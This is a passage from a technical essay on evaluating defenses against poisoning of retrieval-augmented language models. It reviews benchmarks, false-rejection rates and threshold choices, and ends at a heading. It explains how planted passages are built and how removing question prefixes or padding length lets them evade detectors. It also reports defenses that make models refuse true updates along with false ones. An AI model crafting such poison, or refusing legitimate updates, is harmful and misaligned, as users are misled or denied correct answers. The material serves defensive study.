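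A tester can compare two releases of the test set by running the same open model on both. A downloaded model doesn't change, so a model from 2024 still won't contain facts from 2026 in ten years' time. If its loss in the prior-outdated group rises from 20% to 30% under an unchanged defense, the new questions or documents are probably harder. Its result also provides a baseline for newer models tested on the same release.

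Evaluators also have to sort the questions again for each new model, and the prior-outdated group may be small. If a defense loses 20% of the answers in that group, the 95% margin of error is about 11 points with 50 questions and between five and six with 200. Without retrieval, a current model may give an outdated answer to only a quarter of the candidate questions, so a release might need 800 changed facts to get 200 questions in the group.

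## Using counterfactual documents and matched true and false updates

Real facts that have changed are hard to find in large numbers, and new models soon learn them. Testers can instead write as many counterfactual documents as they need, each contradicting what a model remembers. But most counterfactual documents are false, and a defense is right to reject a false document. A test of false rejections therefore also needs documents that the defense should accept.

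### Swapped names, written passages and invented events

The simplest method is to edit a real passage. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organization or place. They replaced every mention of the answer in the supporting passage with another answer of the same type, so that in one passage the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of Germany. Using only questions that the model had answered correctly before the swap, they calculated a memorization ratio:

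M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is how often the model still gives the original answer, and p_s is how often it gives the substitute. A T5 language model trained on Natural Questions still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, while one trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, did so up to 75% of the time.

A swap changes a name but leaves the rest of the passage as it was. In an example from Xie, Zhang and colleagues' *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), ChatGPT read a passage in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument, and still answered Washington, D.C. A model may resist such a passage because the passage is incoherent, so its resistance tells us little about how it would treat a well-written report. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) makes the swaps more plausible by taking substitutes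 from datasets that list alternative answers to the same questions.

Xie and colleagues instead asked a model for its answer and a supporting passage from memory, then changed the answer and had ChatGPT write a whole new passage to support the change. A second model checked that each passage supported its answer. They dropped any question on which the first model changed its answer after reading its own passage, since its memory of that fact was not firm.

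The models adopted the answers in these passages far more often. When GPT-4 was given only two passages, both contradicting its remembered answer, it kept that answer in 8.9% of the replies that chose either the remembered answer or the passages' answer. Adding one passage that supported the remembered answer, while keeping the two contrary ones, raised this to 50.3%. For ChatGPT, the share rose from 3.7% to 30.0%. Astute RAG and TrustRAG both add a passage from the model's memory, so this experiment gives a rough idea of how much that step alone could lead a model to keep an outdated answer. However, the models are old, and the prompts differ from those of either defense.

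NeoQA goes furthest and invents the events. Glockner and colleagues had GPT-4o write 15 timelines of ten news events each, with fictional people and companies whose names they checked against Wikipedia. For each new event, GPT-4o proposed several mutually exclusive developments and the researchers picked one at random, so that the story couldn't just retell real news under new names. GPT-4o then wrote 1,800 articles and, separately, the questions. Glockner and colleagues discarded 42.5% of the questions because GPT-4o couldn't answer them from the facts it had used to write them.

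Models can sometimes guess even invented facts. Without any articles, GPT-4 Turbo correctly answered 53.6% of the four-option questions that combine two facts, compared with 25% expected by chance. Glockner and colleagues found no obvious giveaways and suspect that a model can predict some of what a similar model has written. A test that uses invented facts therefore still needs the no-document run described earlier.

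### The labeling problem

The memorization ratio used by Xie and colleagues counts a model's rejection of a passage that contradicts its memory the same way whether the passage is true or false. In one of their examples, a model's memorized answer for the producer of the 1963 film *The Cardinal* was Martin Ransohoff, and the passage written to contradict it correctly named Otto Preminger. Rejecting that passage would be a false rejection. In another example, the memorized answer for the capital of the Kingdom of France was Paris, and the contradicting passage named Néma, so the model would be correct to reject it.

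Most counterfactual tests contain only passages like the one about Néma, and reward the model for answering from them. Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), in *FaithEval*, built about 4,900 problems in which the context lacks the answer, contradicts itself or contradicts common knowledge. According to *aiXamine* (2025), a model passes the last group if it follows the false premise. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that models often answer from common knowledge instead, and treats this as a failure. *Context-DPO* (2024) calls a reply "faithful" if it follows an altered document and "stubborn" if it keeps the original fact.

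These labels make sense when a model should follow its documents, as in summarizing a novel, but they are backwards for a poisoning defense. Wang and colleagues, who created RAMDocs, used FaithEval to test how well a system suppresses misinformation, probably drawing on the problems whose documents contradict one another. A low score on FaithEval's counterfactual problems could therefore mean that a defense works. The score shows how often the model failed to follow the documents, but it doesn't measure how many true documents the defense would reject.

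A test set needs a truth label for every document. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) classifies a conflict as temporal if every passage was true at some time, and as misinformation if some passage was factually wrong. To measure false rejections, the label also has to record whether the passage is true when the question is asked, because an outdated passage was also once true.

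*From Internal Conflict to Contextual Adaptation of Language Models* (2024) found that context changes a model's answer more easily for static facts than for facts that change over time or that people dispute. A test that swaps Germany for Taiwan in a sentence about 1917 may therefore overstate how readily models accept updates.

### Giving an invented fact a claim to be believed

When a test uses invented entities, the tester decides what is true. If a NeoQA article reports that a fictional bakery has suspended operations, the report is true, and a defense has no good reason to reject the article. But the model has no memory of the bakery, so nearly every question belongs in the prior-absent group. Such a test can reveal accuracy losses from clustering or from favoring documents that agree with each other, but not losses caused by outdated memory.

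A tester could create that memory by training an open model on the early events of a timeline, and then ask it about the later ones. Glockner and colleagues advise against training on NeoQA, so this would require new timelines. The method would also exclude closed models, and a fact learned in brief extra training may be easier to override than one that appeared thousands of times in the original training data.

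Evaluations can also use private documents. If a user asks how many days of leave Northfield's staff handbook allows, the handbook is right whatever number it gives, but it can still contradict any expectation the model has from other companies' handbooks. This conflict is weaker, since a guess about a typical handbook is much less firm than a memory that Ruth Adler runs Northfield. There are also usually no older public pages to support the guess.

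The third option is to state where a passage comes from. A system can reasonably accept a report of a new chief executive if its records show that the report came from the company's own website last week, even if the tester invented the appointment. But real collections often lack such records, and adding them makes the task easier. Hu and colleagues measured how heavily models rely on them by swapping the labels on correct and misleading documents without changing the text. Swapping the dates lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, and swapping the web domains lowered it by 23.6. A test with stated sources therefore largely measures whether the model relies on the right labels, and it is realistic only if an attacker couldn't have written those labels.

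### Why the two rejection rates are linked

*ClashEval* includes an example of a true correction and a false one for the same question. Asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It changed its answer to 30 mg after reading the reference document, which gives that correct figure. When Wu and colleagues altered the document to give a false figure of 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45, but it kept its answer of 20 when the false figure was 3, 12 or 300.

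Some errors of this kind are unavoidable. Suppose a defense receives only the question, the text of the documents and the model's prior. If a true update and a false one look alike in all three, the defense must reject both at the same rate.

Usually they look somewhat different, and the argument extends to that case. Let x stand for everything the defense receives. Let P(x) be the probability of x when the update is true, Q(x) its probability when the update is false, and r(x) the probability that the defense rejects an update on receiving x. The two rejection rates are

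R_true = Σ P(x) r(x)

R_false = Σ Q(x) r(x)

and the difference between them is

R_false − R_true = Σ [Q(x) − P(x)] r(x)

Since r(x) lies between 0 and 1, this difference is largest when the defense rejects every x that is more common among false updates and accepts all the others. The maximum is the total variation distance between P and Q:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

TV, the total variation distance between the distributions of the two kinds of input, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The two rejection rates differ by at most TV.

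Suppose, for example, that the only useful difference between true and false updates is how much detail they give:

| What the text contains | True updates | False updates |
|---|---|---|
| An exact date and a named source | 50% | 30% |
| An exact date only | 30% | 30% |
| Neither | 20% | 40% |

The total variation distance is ½ × (0.20 + 0 + 0.20) = 0.20. A defense that rejects only the texts with neither detail stops 40% of the false updates and loses 20% of the true ones, which is the largest possible gap between the two rates. By the bound, a defense that stops 90% of the false updates loses at least 70% of the true ones. The actual loss is 83%, because the defense must reject everything in the bottom two rows and two thirds of the top row.

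The argument also applies to the final answer. The share of true updates that a system follows can't exceed the share of false updates it follows by more than TV. If a defense has an attack success rate of 10% on forged updates, and TV is 0.20, it can correctly answer at most 30% of the questions about the matching real updates from the documents. If plain RAG correctly answers 95% of them, the defense lowers accuracy on these questions by at least 65 percentage points.

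We can conclude that a low attack success rate hides such a loss only when the forgeries resemble real updates. Many existing poison sets differ from genuine documents in length or wording, so TV is large and a defense can exploit the difference. However, Kumar and Sahaym point out that published attacks tend to present the injected falsehood as a correction, as a legitimate restatement would.

Nobody knows the TV between real news and real forgeries. If a test finds a gap between the two rates, the TV on those test items is at least that large. Finding no gap doesn't prove that the TV is zero, because a better defense might use a difference that the tested one ignored. General knowledge can also help, since a model trained on text that named Northfield's finance director as the likely successor has some basis for favoring one name over another.

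A defense can avoid the trade-off by using more evidence, such as when the system first collected a page, who published it, or whether an independent source reports the same thing. This evidence helps only to the extent that an attacker can't imitate it. A date in the text is easy to forge, and multiple copies of a story planted by one person don't count as independent reports.

### True and false passages about new events

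*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) is the closest benchmark to a matched test. It pairs each of 3,629 questions with three passages of similar length, all written by Gemini 3 Flash in the same news style: one supports the correct answer, one supports a planted false answer, and one lacks enough information to answer the question. About half of the questions concern events before the tested models' training cutoffs, and the rest concern later events.

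The results in the table come from a prompt that lets the model use both the passage and what it learned in training, and choose the answer it judges correct when the two conflict. Each cell gives the share of correct answers with the true passage, then the share of planted answers with the false one.

| Model | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92.3% / 42.7% | 86.9% / 92.0% |
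| o4-mini | 85.8% / 33.9% | 86.2% / 80.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.2% / 82.1% | 86.6% / 94.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 82.9% / 80.8% | 82.0% / 88.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.4% / 79.9% | 82.7% / 93.4% |

For events before the cutoff, GPT-5.1 and o4-mini gave the correct answer with the true passage about 50 points more often than they gave the planted answer with the false one. Most of that gap came from the models' memory. For later events, the gap shrank to six points for o4-mini, and the other four models gave the planted answer with the false passage more often than the correct answer with the true one. One possible reason is that Gemini chose planted answers that were easy to state and match, whereas the correct answers came from an existing dataset.

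Lai and Huang then tried other prompts, including Adversarial-Aware, a prompt with a statement that the passage may be deliberately misleading and an instruction to put the model's own knowledge first, as in a knowledge-consistency defense. On events before the cutoff, it lowered the rate of planted answers for all five models, by about 20 points for GPT-5.1, while accuracy with true passages changed by less than one point. A developer who tested only on such events would conclude that favoring the model's memory does not reduce accuracy with true passages.

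On 902 later questions, tested only with o4-mini, the same prompt cut planted answers from 82.3% to 75.2% and lowered accuracy with true passages by 2.5 points. It avoided about 64 false answers and lost about 23 correct ones. But o4-mini could answer 10% of all the later questions without a passage, some of them because they ask about older facts, such as the office Justin Fairfax held in Virginia from 2018 to 2022. Leaving out the questions it could answer without a passage would show whether the prompt still avoids more false answers than it loses correct ones.

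Another prompt, Verify, instructs the model to check whether the passage is sufficient and trustworthy, and to abstain if it isn't. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Lai and Huang ran only on the later events, Verify reduced planted answers by 10.7 points and correct answers by 15.6. With Llama 4 Maverick, the reductions were 12.0 and 19.5 points. Nearly all the change came from refusals. In these cases, the check made the models refuse more often without making them better at distinguishing true passages from false ones.

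FutureBench probably understates how much accuracy models lose by favoring an outdated memory. Many questions about new events have no earlier answer, so the model often has no remembered answer to compare with the passage. In that case, the Adversarial-Aware prompt instructs it to use the passage cautiously. Lai and Huang also used single passages without sources and tested prompts instead of full defenses such as Astute RAG.

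### A matched design

A matched test of a knowledge-consistency defense would start with a question on which the model gives an outdated answer. For Northfield, that answer is Ruth Adler. The tester prepares a true report that Daniel Vega has replaced her and a false report that, say, Martin Hale has. The two reports should match in length, style, number of copies and position, and appear among the same older pages. The defended system then answers the question once with each report.

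One model should write both reports from the same outline. If a journalist wrote the true one and a language model the false one, a defense could pass by recognizing machine-written text. Lai and Huang's program regenerated a false passage if it lacked the planted answer or contained the correct one. This catches simple mistakes, but a passage can contain a name without supporting it, so a check like Xie and colleagues' is worth adding. Hale must also be about as plausible as Vega. A tester can check this by asking the model, without documents, which of the two is more likely to be the successor.

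Each pair then has one of four results:

| Answer with the true report | Answer with the false report | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| Vega | Adler, or a refusal | Separated the two |
| Vega | Hale | Followed both reports |
| Adler, or a refusal | Adler, or a refusal | Rejected both reports |
| Adler, or a refusal | Hale | Followed only the false report |

Suppose two defenses each answer Hale, or the equivalent, on 20 of 200 pairs. Both have an attack success rate of 10%, even if the first follows 30 of the true reports and the second follows 150. In that case, the first has mostly stopped accepting updates, while the second can tell many true updates from false ones.

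The outcome in the last row of the table does occur, perverse as it may look. Under the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.1 answered 958 of the pre-cutoff questions correctly with either passage. On 186 of those, under Verify, it gave the planted answer with the false passage and refused with the true one. Two separate averages would show that both scores had fallen, but not that they had fallen on the same questions.

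Invented facts can be used to check the test itself. If Northfield doesn't exist, the tester can toss a coin to decide whether Vega or Hale is the real successor. A defense that has only the text should then do no better than chance at telling the true report from the false one. If it does better, the reports contain an accidental clue, which the tester should find before using the same method on real facts.

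A second round can give the true report the evidence that real news would have, such as a collection date, a company web address or an independent confirmation. The false report gets only what an attacker could plausibly supply. A defense that uses this evidence well should tell the true report from the false one in more pairs than in the first round. The test is still somewhat artificial because it keeps lengths and copy counts equal, while real news may spread to hundreds of pages. The results therefore show how well the defense distinguishes the reports in a given pair, not how often it would fail in use.

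### Socrates-RAG's 48 invented worlds

In *Socrates-RAG*, Zhao, Zou and Liu (2026) tested whether a system can find the independent confirmation for itself. They wrote 48 small fictional worlds about people, archives and vaults. In each, the system starts with a provisional notice and several coordinated pages that support the same false answer. An official record with the right answer is in the searchable collection, but the system doesn't receive it at the start. One search can find this record in half of the worlds. In the other half, the system needs a detail from another record before it can run the second search.

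Their method, Socrates-RAG, identifies an unresolved point that would decide between the competing answers and searches for it. The comparison system uses the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to write ordinary search queries, with the same limit of two searches. Socrates-RAG answered 45 of the 48 questions correctly and the comparison system answered 38. Only Socrates-RAG was correct in eight of the paired cases, only the comparison system was correct in one, and the two tied in 39 (p = 0.039). Both solved all 24 of the one-search worlds, so the difference came from the others.

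The benchmark pairs two ways of searching the same world rather than a true update with a false one. Every world starts with a false notice, so a system that always distrusted the first notice would lose no accuracy. The benchmark therefore can't measure false rejections. It also relies on official records that are always genuine, while a real attacker might forge one. Because the worlds are fictional, the model has no outdated memory that could conflict with an update.

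Zhao and colleagues also ran an adapted version of TrustRAG on the initial documents, without any searches, and it gave 24 wrong answers and 24 refusals. They reasonably present this as the expected result when the decisive record is missing. But suppose each world had a twin with the same initial documents, in which the notice was true. TrustRAG would receive the same input and, apart from random variation, behave the same way. If its 24 wrong answers were the ones in the notices, it would get those 24 right in the twins but still refuse the other 24, missing half of the true notices. Socrates-RAG could do better on the twins, because its searches would retrieve an official record that confirms the notice in one world and contradicts it in the other.

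## Counting truthful documents that a defense removes

Matched pairs of reports show whether a defense can tell a true update from a forged one. But in ordinary use, nearly all the documents a defense screens are genuine, so the harm it does also depends on how many of them it removes. Measuring that harm requires counting the genuine documents removed as well as the right and wrong answers.

### Two error rates, one setting

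A filter that accepts or removes each document can make two kinds of mistake:

| | The defense removes it | The defense keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted document | Correct | Miss |
| Clean document | False rejection | Correct |

The miss rate is the share of planted documents the defense keeps. The false-rejection rate, which most papers call the false-positive rate, is the share of clean documents it removes. A clean document is one that no attacker planted. It may still be outdated or off topic, in which case removing it does little harm.

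Neither rate means much alone, because a filter can avoid all misses by removing every document, or avoid rejecting clean documents by removing none. Many filters score each document and remove those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold catches more planted documents but also discards more clean ones. The threshold or rule in use, called the operating point, determines both rates.

Kumar and Sahaym looked for the false-rejection rate in 21 published evaluations of defenses, not including Astute RAG's. Twelve, including those of TrustRAG, ReliabilityRAG, SeCon-RAG and RADAR, didn't give one for the setting the defense actually uses. Counting TrustRAG among the twelve is a little harsh, because Zhou and colleagues do publish a "clean retention rate" for the clustering stage, which gives the false-rejection rate when subtracted from 100%.

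### What the filters removed

Kumar and Sahaym then ran ten defenses, three of them versions of their own scorer, on the same retrieved documents. These came from four collections: the general collection used for NQ, medical abstracts, financial reports and legal contracts. The table shows four of the defenses under the PoisonedRAG attack. Each cell gives the share of planted documents the defense missed, then the share of clean documents it removed.

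| Defense | NQ | Medical | Financial | Legal | Average clean removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% / 14.9% | 0% / 1.4% | 0.9% / 66.5% | 0.4% / 14.7% | 24.4% |
| Contradiction filter | 93.5% / 45.8% | 100% / 18.5% | 96.1% / 53.2% | 79.3% / 50.7% | 42.0% |
| RAGuard | 19.1% / 6.5% | 0% / 11.5% | 14.6% / 10.4% | 7.8% / 10.8% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 100% / 0.5% | 6.2% / 0% | 100% / 0.5% | 55.1% / 0% | 0.3% |

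TrustRAG's clustering stage missed poisoned documents at about the same rate in all four collections. But it removed one in 70 clean documents from the medical lists and two in three from the financial lists. Company reports share much standard wording, which may be why the filter misclassified so many of them as copies.

The contradiction filter, a re-implementation of ReliabilityRAG's, did worse than removing documents at random: it discarded 42% of the clean documents and only about 8% of the planted ones. The filter keeps the largest set of documents that agree with each other, and this was probably often the planted set, because the attacker planted five agreeing passages per question. The test was therefore unfair to the method, which needs planted documents to be in the minority.

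Most of these figures come from re-implementations, which can contain errors. Kumar and Sahaym reported in an earlier draft that a filter called DRS removed 94.5% of clean medical documents, but the rate was 3.5% after they corrected a fault in their re-implementation. They also ran TrustRAG's released code on lists of five clean and five planted passages for NQ questions. It removed 99.6% of the planted passages and 12.2% of the clean ones, with a 95% interval from 7.8% to 17.2% for the clean ones. The 12.2% agrees fairly well with the 14.9% in the table, but there is no such check for the 66.5% on financial reports.

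The 12.2% may also be low for ordinary use, because half of the passages in that test were planted. In Zhou and colleagues' own NQ tests, the filter removed 8% of clean documents when the attacker planted four passages per question, 13.8% with one, and 15% with none. On MS-MARCO the rates were 12%, 28% and 29.4%. When there is no tight group of planted passages for the clustering to remove, it may remove a group of similar clean documents instead.

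When only one passage was planted, Zhou and colleagues report that the filter had an F1 score of 3.1% on NQ. F1 combines the share of planted passages caught with the share of removals that were correct. If every list of five held one planted passage, that score implies that the filter caught two or three of 100 planted passages and removed about 55 of 400 clean ones. They intend the second stage to handle single planted passages, so the misses are by design, but the filter still removes the clean documents.

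The share of documents the filter removes from unpoisoned lists also depends on the embedding model. On NQ, it was 12.4% with BGE and 25.8% with BERT. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the filter works with any of the three models they tried, which is fair as a claim about catching large groups of planted passages.

### A good ranking with a bad threshold

Some papers summarize a detector's performance with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen planted document gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 1 means every planted document scores above every clean one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

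AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can't show whether the threshold is well chosen. Suppose three planted documents score 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, all the clean ones score below 0.20, and the system removes anything above 0.50. The AUROC is a perfect 1, yet the system misses every planted document. With a threshold of 0.25, it would have removed all three and kept every clean document.

Something similar happened to Kumar and Sahaym's own scorer. It made no errors on the original medical test. They then padded the planted passages with shuffled words to the length of genuine abstracts. The AUROC was still 0.953, but the scorer missed 98.6% of the planted passages at the threshold in use. It would have missed 32.1% at a threshold that removed 5% of clean documents.

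The scorer had learned from its training data that short documents were usually planted, so it rated the padded ones as safe. When the test was repeated without the length feature, it missed only 2.6% of them. TrustRAG's first stage gives a decision without a score, so it has no AUROC, but the same padding raised its miss rate from zero to 82.7%.

### Clues in how the attacker wrote the poison

Kumar and Sahaym found two clues that can reveal the planted passages in the poison sets used to test defenses. One is length, and the other is the target question, which PoisonedRAG places in front of every planted passage. Of the 21 evaluations they surveyed, eight definitely used passages with the question in front, and five more had a length or repetition clue instead. In the evaluation of a detector called D-SCAN, for example, planted passages had 119 to 162 words while every clean one had exactly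 100, and word count alone separated the two with an AUROC of 0.999.

To test how much the question prefix matters, Kumar and Sahaym wrote a detector that does little more than check whether a document contains the question. On NQ it caught every planted passage and removed only 2.5% of clean documents, a better result than any published defense in the comparison. They then deleted only the prefix from the planted passages. The retriever still returned 93% of those passages, but the simple detector missed 88.2% of them. The miss rate of RAGuard, which scores documents by their wording and their similarity to the question, rose from 19.1% to 76.3%.

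RAGuard's false-rejection rate changed little, from 6.5% to 6.1%. Quoting either figure could mislead, because RAGuard would need a lower threshold to catch most of the passages without the prefix, and it would then remove more clean documents.

Deleting the prefix hardly affected the released TrustRAG code when it received the same ten passages, because its clustering relies instead on the similarity of five passages from one generator.

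A defense can also appear to remove few truthful documents because few were retrieved in the first place. When the released code filtered only the top five results, planted passages took all five places on 86 of 100 questions, and TrustRAG returned no documents on 84. Only about 21 clean documents were retrieved across all 100 questions. The code removed two of them, a rate of 9.5% with an interval from zero to 28.6%.

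Kumar and Sahaym acknowledge that their tests were limited. They used 40 questions per collection, one retriever and one poisoning rate, and their collections held 21,000 to 34,000 documents, where others use millions. They generated the planted text from templates for every collection except NQ. Their account of the clues predicts which collections make detection look easy, but for individual defenses it predicted the wrong direction in 40 of 90 cases. They also planned a test on legitimate updates but cut it for lack of computing time, so they did not measure how often a filter rejects real news.

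### The stage nobody has counted here

All of these rates describe filters based on wording, similarity or contradictions between documents. Kumar and Sahaym ran only TrustRAG's first stage, and Zhou and colleagues report retention rates only for that stage. For the second stage, which uses the model's memory, their main results give accuracy and attack success instead. So neither 12.2% nor 24.4% estimates how often TrustRAG rejects a document for contradicting the model's memory.

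Counting those rejections is harder because the second stage writes a consolidated text and doesn't list the documents it kept. For each clean document that supports the correct answer, a tester could check whether that answer still appears in the consolidated text. Repeating the run without the memory passage would show how many of the rejections depend on the prior. Astute RAG keeps conflicting documents until the final choice, so the tester would instead count the supporting documents in groups the model didn't choose.

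### Most removals are of genuine documents

A false-rejection rate of 12.2% may sound tolerable next to a catch rate of 99.6%. How the two compare in practice depends on how common planted documents are. If π is the planted share of the documents screened, d is the share of planted documents the filter removes, and f is its false-rejection rate, then

share of removals that are clean = (1 − π)f / [(1 − π)f + πd]

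Suppose that a system screens 100,000 documents at the rates of the released TrustRAG code:

| Planted share | Planted documents removed | Clean documents removed | Clean share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49,800 | 6,100 | 10.9% |
| 10% | 9,960 | 10,980 | 52.4% |
| 1% | 996 | 12,078 | 92.4% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 12,188 | 99.2% |

The first row matches the conditions of the experiment, where most removals were correct. In the last row, the filter discards about 122 genuine documents for each planted one, so someone reviewing its removals would soon start ignoring them.

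The real planted share is unknown and surely varies between questions, since an attacker may fill half the results for one question and leave millions of others alone. The last row is therefore a better guide for the questions nobody has attacked, and the first row for the few that somebody has. Many of the 12,188 documents would also be irrelevant to the question or repeat information in others, so the number of wrong answers would be much smaller.

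### When every supporting document goes

A question is in trouble when the filter removes all the documents that support the right answer. If r documents support it, and the filter removes each independently with probability f, it removes them all with probability

f^r

At the false-rejection rates measured for TrustRAG's first stage, that gives:

| False-rejection rate | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
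| 12.2% (NQ, released code) | 12.2% | 1.5% | 0.18% |
| 24.4% (four-collection average) | 24.4% | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| 66.5% (financial reports) | 66.5% | 44.2% | 29.4% |

When each question has three supporting documents, a filter with the lowest rate leaves fewer than two questions in 1,000 without support. This helps explain how a filter can discard one clean document in eight and still score well on clean accuracy. For a familiar fact, several pages usually give the answer, and the model may also have learned it in training.

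A fresh fact has neither protection. On the morning Northfield announces its new chief executive, r may be 1, and the other documents in the list are older pages that name Adler. Redundancy also protects against poisoning. When Zhang and colleagues expanded the NQ collection with more texts containing the correct answer, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11%, and that of a version of CorruptRAG fell from 88% to 50%. A defense is therefore more useful for new facts, because they are easier to attack, but it is also more likely to remove the few documents that state them.

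Some developers say openly that their defense relies on redundancy. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) describe a filter that removes passages that receive unusually high attention from the model while it writes its answer. They assume that at least two genuine passages support the correct answer. They acknowledge that if very few do, those passages may also receive high attention and be removed. A lone report about Vega could be removed this way if the model based its answer on it.

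Choudhary and colleagues report an average false-positive rate of 24% on clean retrievals. This must be the share of lists that lost a passage, because the filter could remove at most one passage in ten. At the threshold they chose, the average for Mistral-7B and Llama 2 over three question sets was also about 24%, and accuracy fell by about five percentage points. That is a net loss of roughly one correct answer for every five lists that lost a passage. This is a large loss from removing one passage in ten, although the filter also reorders the passages, which may account for some of it. Removing passages at random would probably have reduced accuracy less, since this filter picks out the passages that the answer depends on most.

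The formula f^r also assumes that removals are independent, which is false when a defense checks documents against the model's memory. If Adler is in the model's memory, every report about Vega contradicts it in the same way, so a rule that rejects the first report for that reason will probably reject the second and third as well.

If each question has three supporting documents, a defense that removes 12.2% of them independently leaves 0.18% of questions without support. A defense that removes all three on 12.2% of questions and none on the rest has the same document-level rate, but it leaves 12.2% of questions without support, 67 times as many. A test should therefore also report the share of questions that lost every supporting document, especially for a defense based on the prior or on clustering, which removes similar documents as a group.

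### Setting the threshold from the costs

Where to set the threshold depends on which error does more damage. Kumar and Sahaym use a standard rule that they credit to Elkan's 2001 work on cost-sensitive learning. Let p be the probability that a document is planted, and let ρ be the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false block, which is their term for removing a clean document. Keeping the document has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. Removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false block. Removal is the cheaper choice when

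p ≥ 1 / (1 + ρ)

Suppose a filter gives the report about Vega a 20% chance of being planted. A news service that considers the two errors equally bad has ρ = 1 and a threshold of 0.5, so it keeps the report. A bank that considers a miss nine times as bad as a false block has a threshold of 0.1, so it removes the report. At that threshold, the bank accepts up to nine false blocks to prevent one miss.

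The rule works only if p is a realistic probability, which means it must reflect the base rate. If one document in 1,000 is planted, a document that the released TrustRAG code removes has only about a 0.8% chance of being planted. Removing it is worthwhile only if a miss does at least 122 times as much harm as a false block. Scores from a trained detector can mislead in the same way. Planted documents made up 34.3% of the data on which Kumar and Sahaym calibrated their scorer. If that share fell to 0.1% and nothing else changed, a document that the scorer gives a 50% chance of being planted would really have a chance of about 0.2%.

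In 12 of the 26 combinations of collection and attack tested, the choice of threshold made no difference. A plain threshold of 0.5, the cost-based one and a third adjusted for source reliability led to identical decisions on every document, because the clues in the poison had pushed nearly all the scores close to 0 or 1. On legal documents with padded poison, where more scores fell in between, the cost-based threshold cut misses from 6.3% to 3.6% but raised false rejections from 4.1% to 8.1%.

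The rule also treats every false block in a deployment as equally harmful, but in news the harm depends on how many other reports cover the same subject. Removing one of eight reports about Vega does almost no harm, while removing the only one can leave the question unanswered. If losing the only report were nine times as harmful to the bank as the rule assumes, ρ would fall from 9 to 1 and the threshold would rise from 0.1 to 0.5, enough to keep the report. The higher threshold would also make it easier for a lone forgery to get through.

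## Reporting refusals, lost answers and false rejections together

The number of documents a filter removes is a poor guide to how many correct answers the system loses. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows this with its own filter, which drops near-copies of other documents and then removes the cluster that looks most like planted text. With no attack, the filter removed 11.4% of clean documents, and the system answered 90% of the questions correctly. Adding near-identical copies of correct passages raised removals to 27.2%, but accuracy stayed at 90% because one copy of each passage survived. Adding paraphrases instead raised removals to 35.6% and lowered accuracy to 72%. The paraphrases were too different for the filter to recognize as copies, but similar enough to form a cluster that it then removed.

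*CamoDocs* (2026) reports a more extreme case on NeoQA, the set of invented news events. With no attack, TrustRAG removed 98% of the retrieved documents, and the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 29% to about 5%. The model scored 3% with no documents, so the missing documents explain nearly all of the loss. Even the most permissive threshold, 0.99, removed 64% of the documents and left accuracy at 13%.

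A defense can also keep a document but give an answer that contradicts it. Astute RAG would do this if it answered "Ruth Adler" when a report in its prompt named Daniel Vega.

### Lost and gained answers

Comparing answers catches both kinds of loss. Out of N questions, let L be the number of lost answers, which plain RAG gets right and the defended system doesn't, and let G be the number of gained answers, where the reverse is true. The change in accuracy is the difference between them:

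defended accuracy − plain accuracy = (G − L) / N

The lost-answer rate is L divided by the number of questions plain RAG answered correctly. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) uses a similar measure for software updates, the negative flip rate, which is the fraction of all N cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

Offsetting changes are common in other areas of machine learning. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found that compressing a language model can change many answers, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, while accuracy stays about the same. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 published comparisons of this kind. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of them, but in 128 of those they answered different sets of questions correctly.

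The table shows four invented defenses on 200 questions, of which plain RAG answers 160 correctly (80%).

| Defense | Lost | Gained | Clean accuracy | McNemar p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.0 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 80% | 1.0 |
| C | 12 | 2 | 75% | 0.013 |
| D | 40 | 30 | 75% | 0.28 |

McNemar's test, the standard paired test, uses only the L + G questions on which exactly one system is right. If the defense made no difference on average, each of these would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

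Defense B loses ten times as many answers as A, but the test gives both the same result because each has a net change of zero. C and D both lower accuracy by five points. The test detects the drop for C but not for D, even though D loses more than three times as many answers, because D's losses and gains are more evenly split. A high p-value is therefore not evidence that a defense loses few answers.

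It isn't evidence of equal accuracy either, as Singh points out. To show that two systems are about equally accurate, a tester has to declare a margin m in advance and use enough questions to rule out a larger difference. If d is the share of questions on which exactly one system is right, the usual requirement (80% power, assuming no true difference) is

n ≈ 6.18 d / m²

For defense B, d is 0.20, so testing a margin of five points takes about 495 questions, and testing a margin of two points takes about 3,090. But B could pass this test too, because the margin applies to the net change. If all 20 of its losses were on questions where the model's memory was outdated, only separate counts for those questions would show it.

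### Counting refusals

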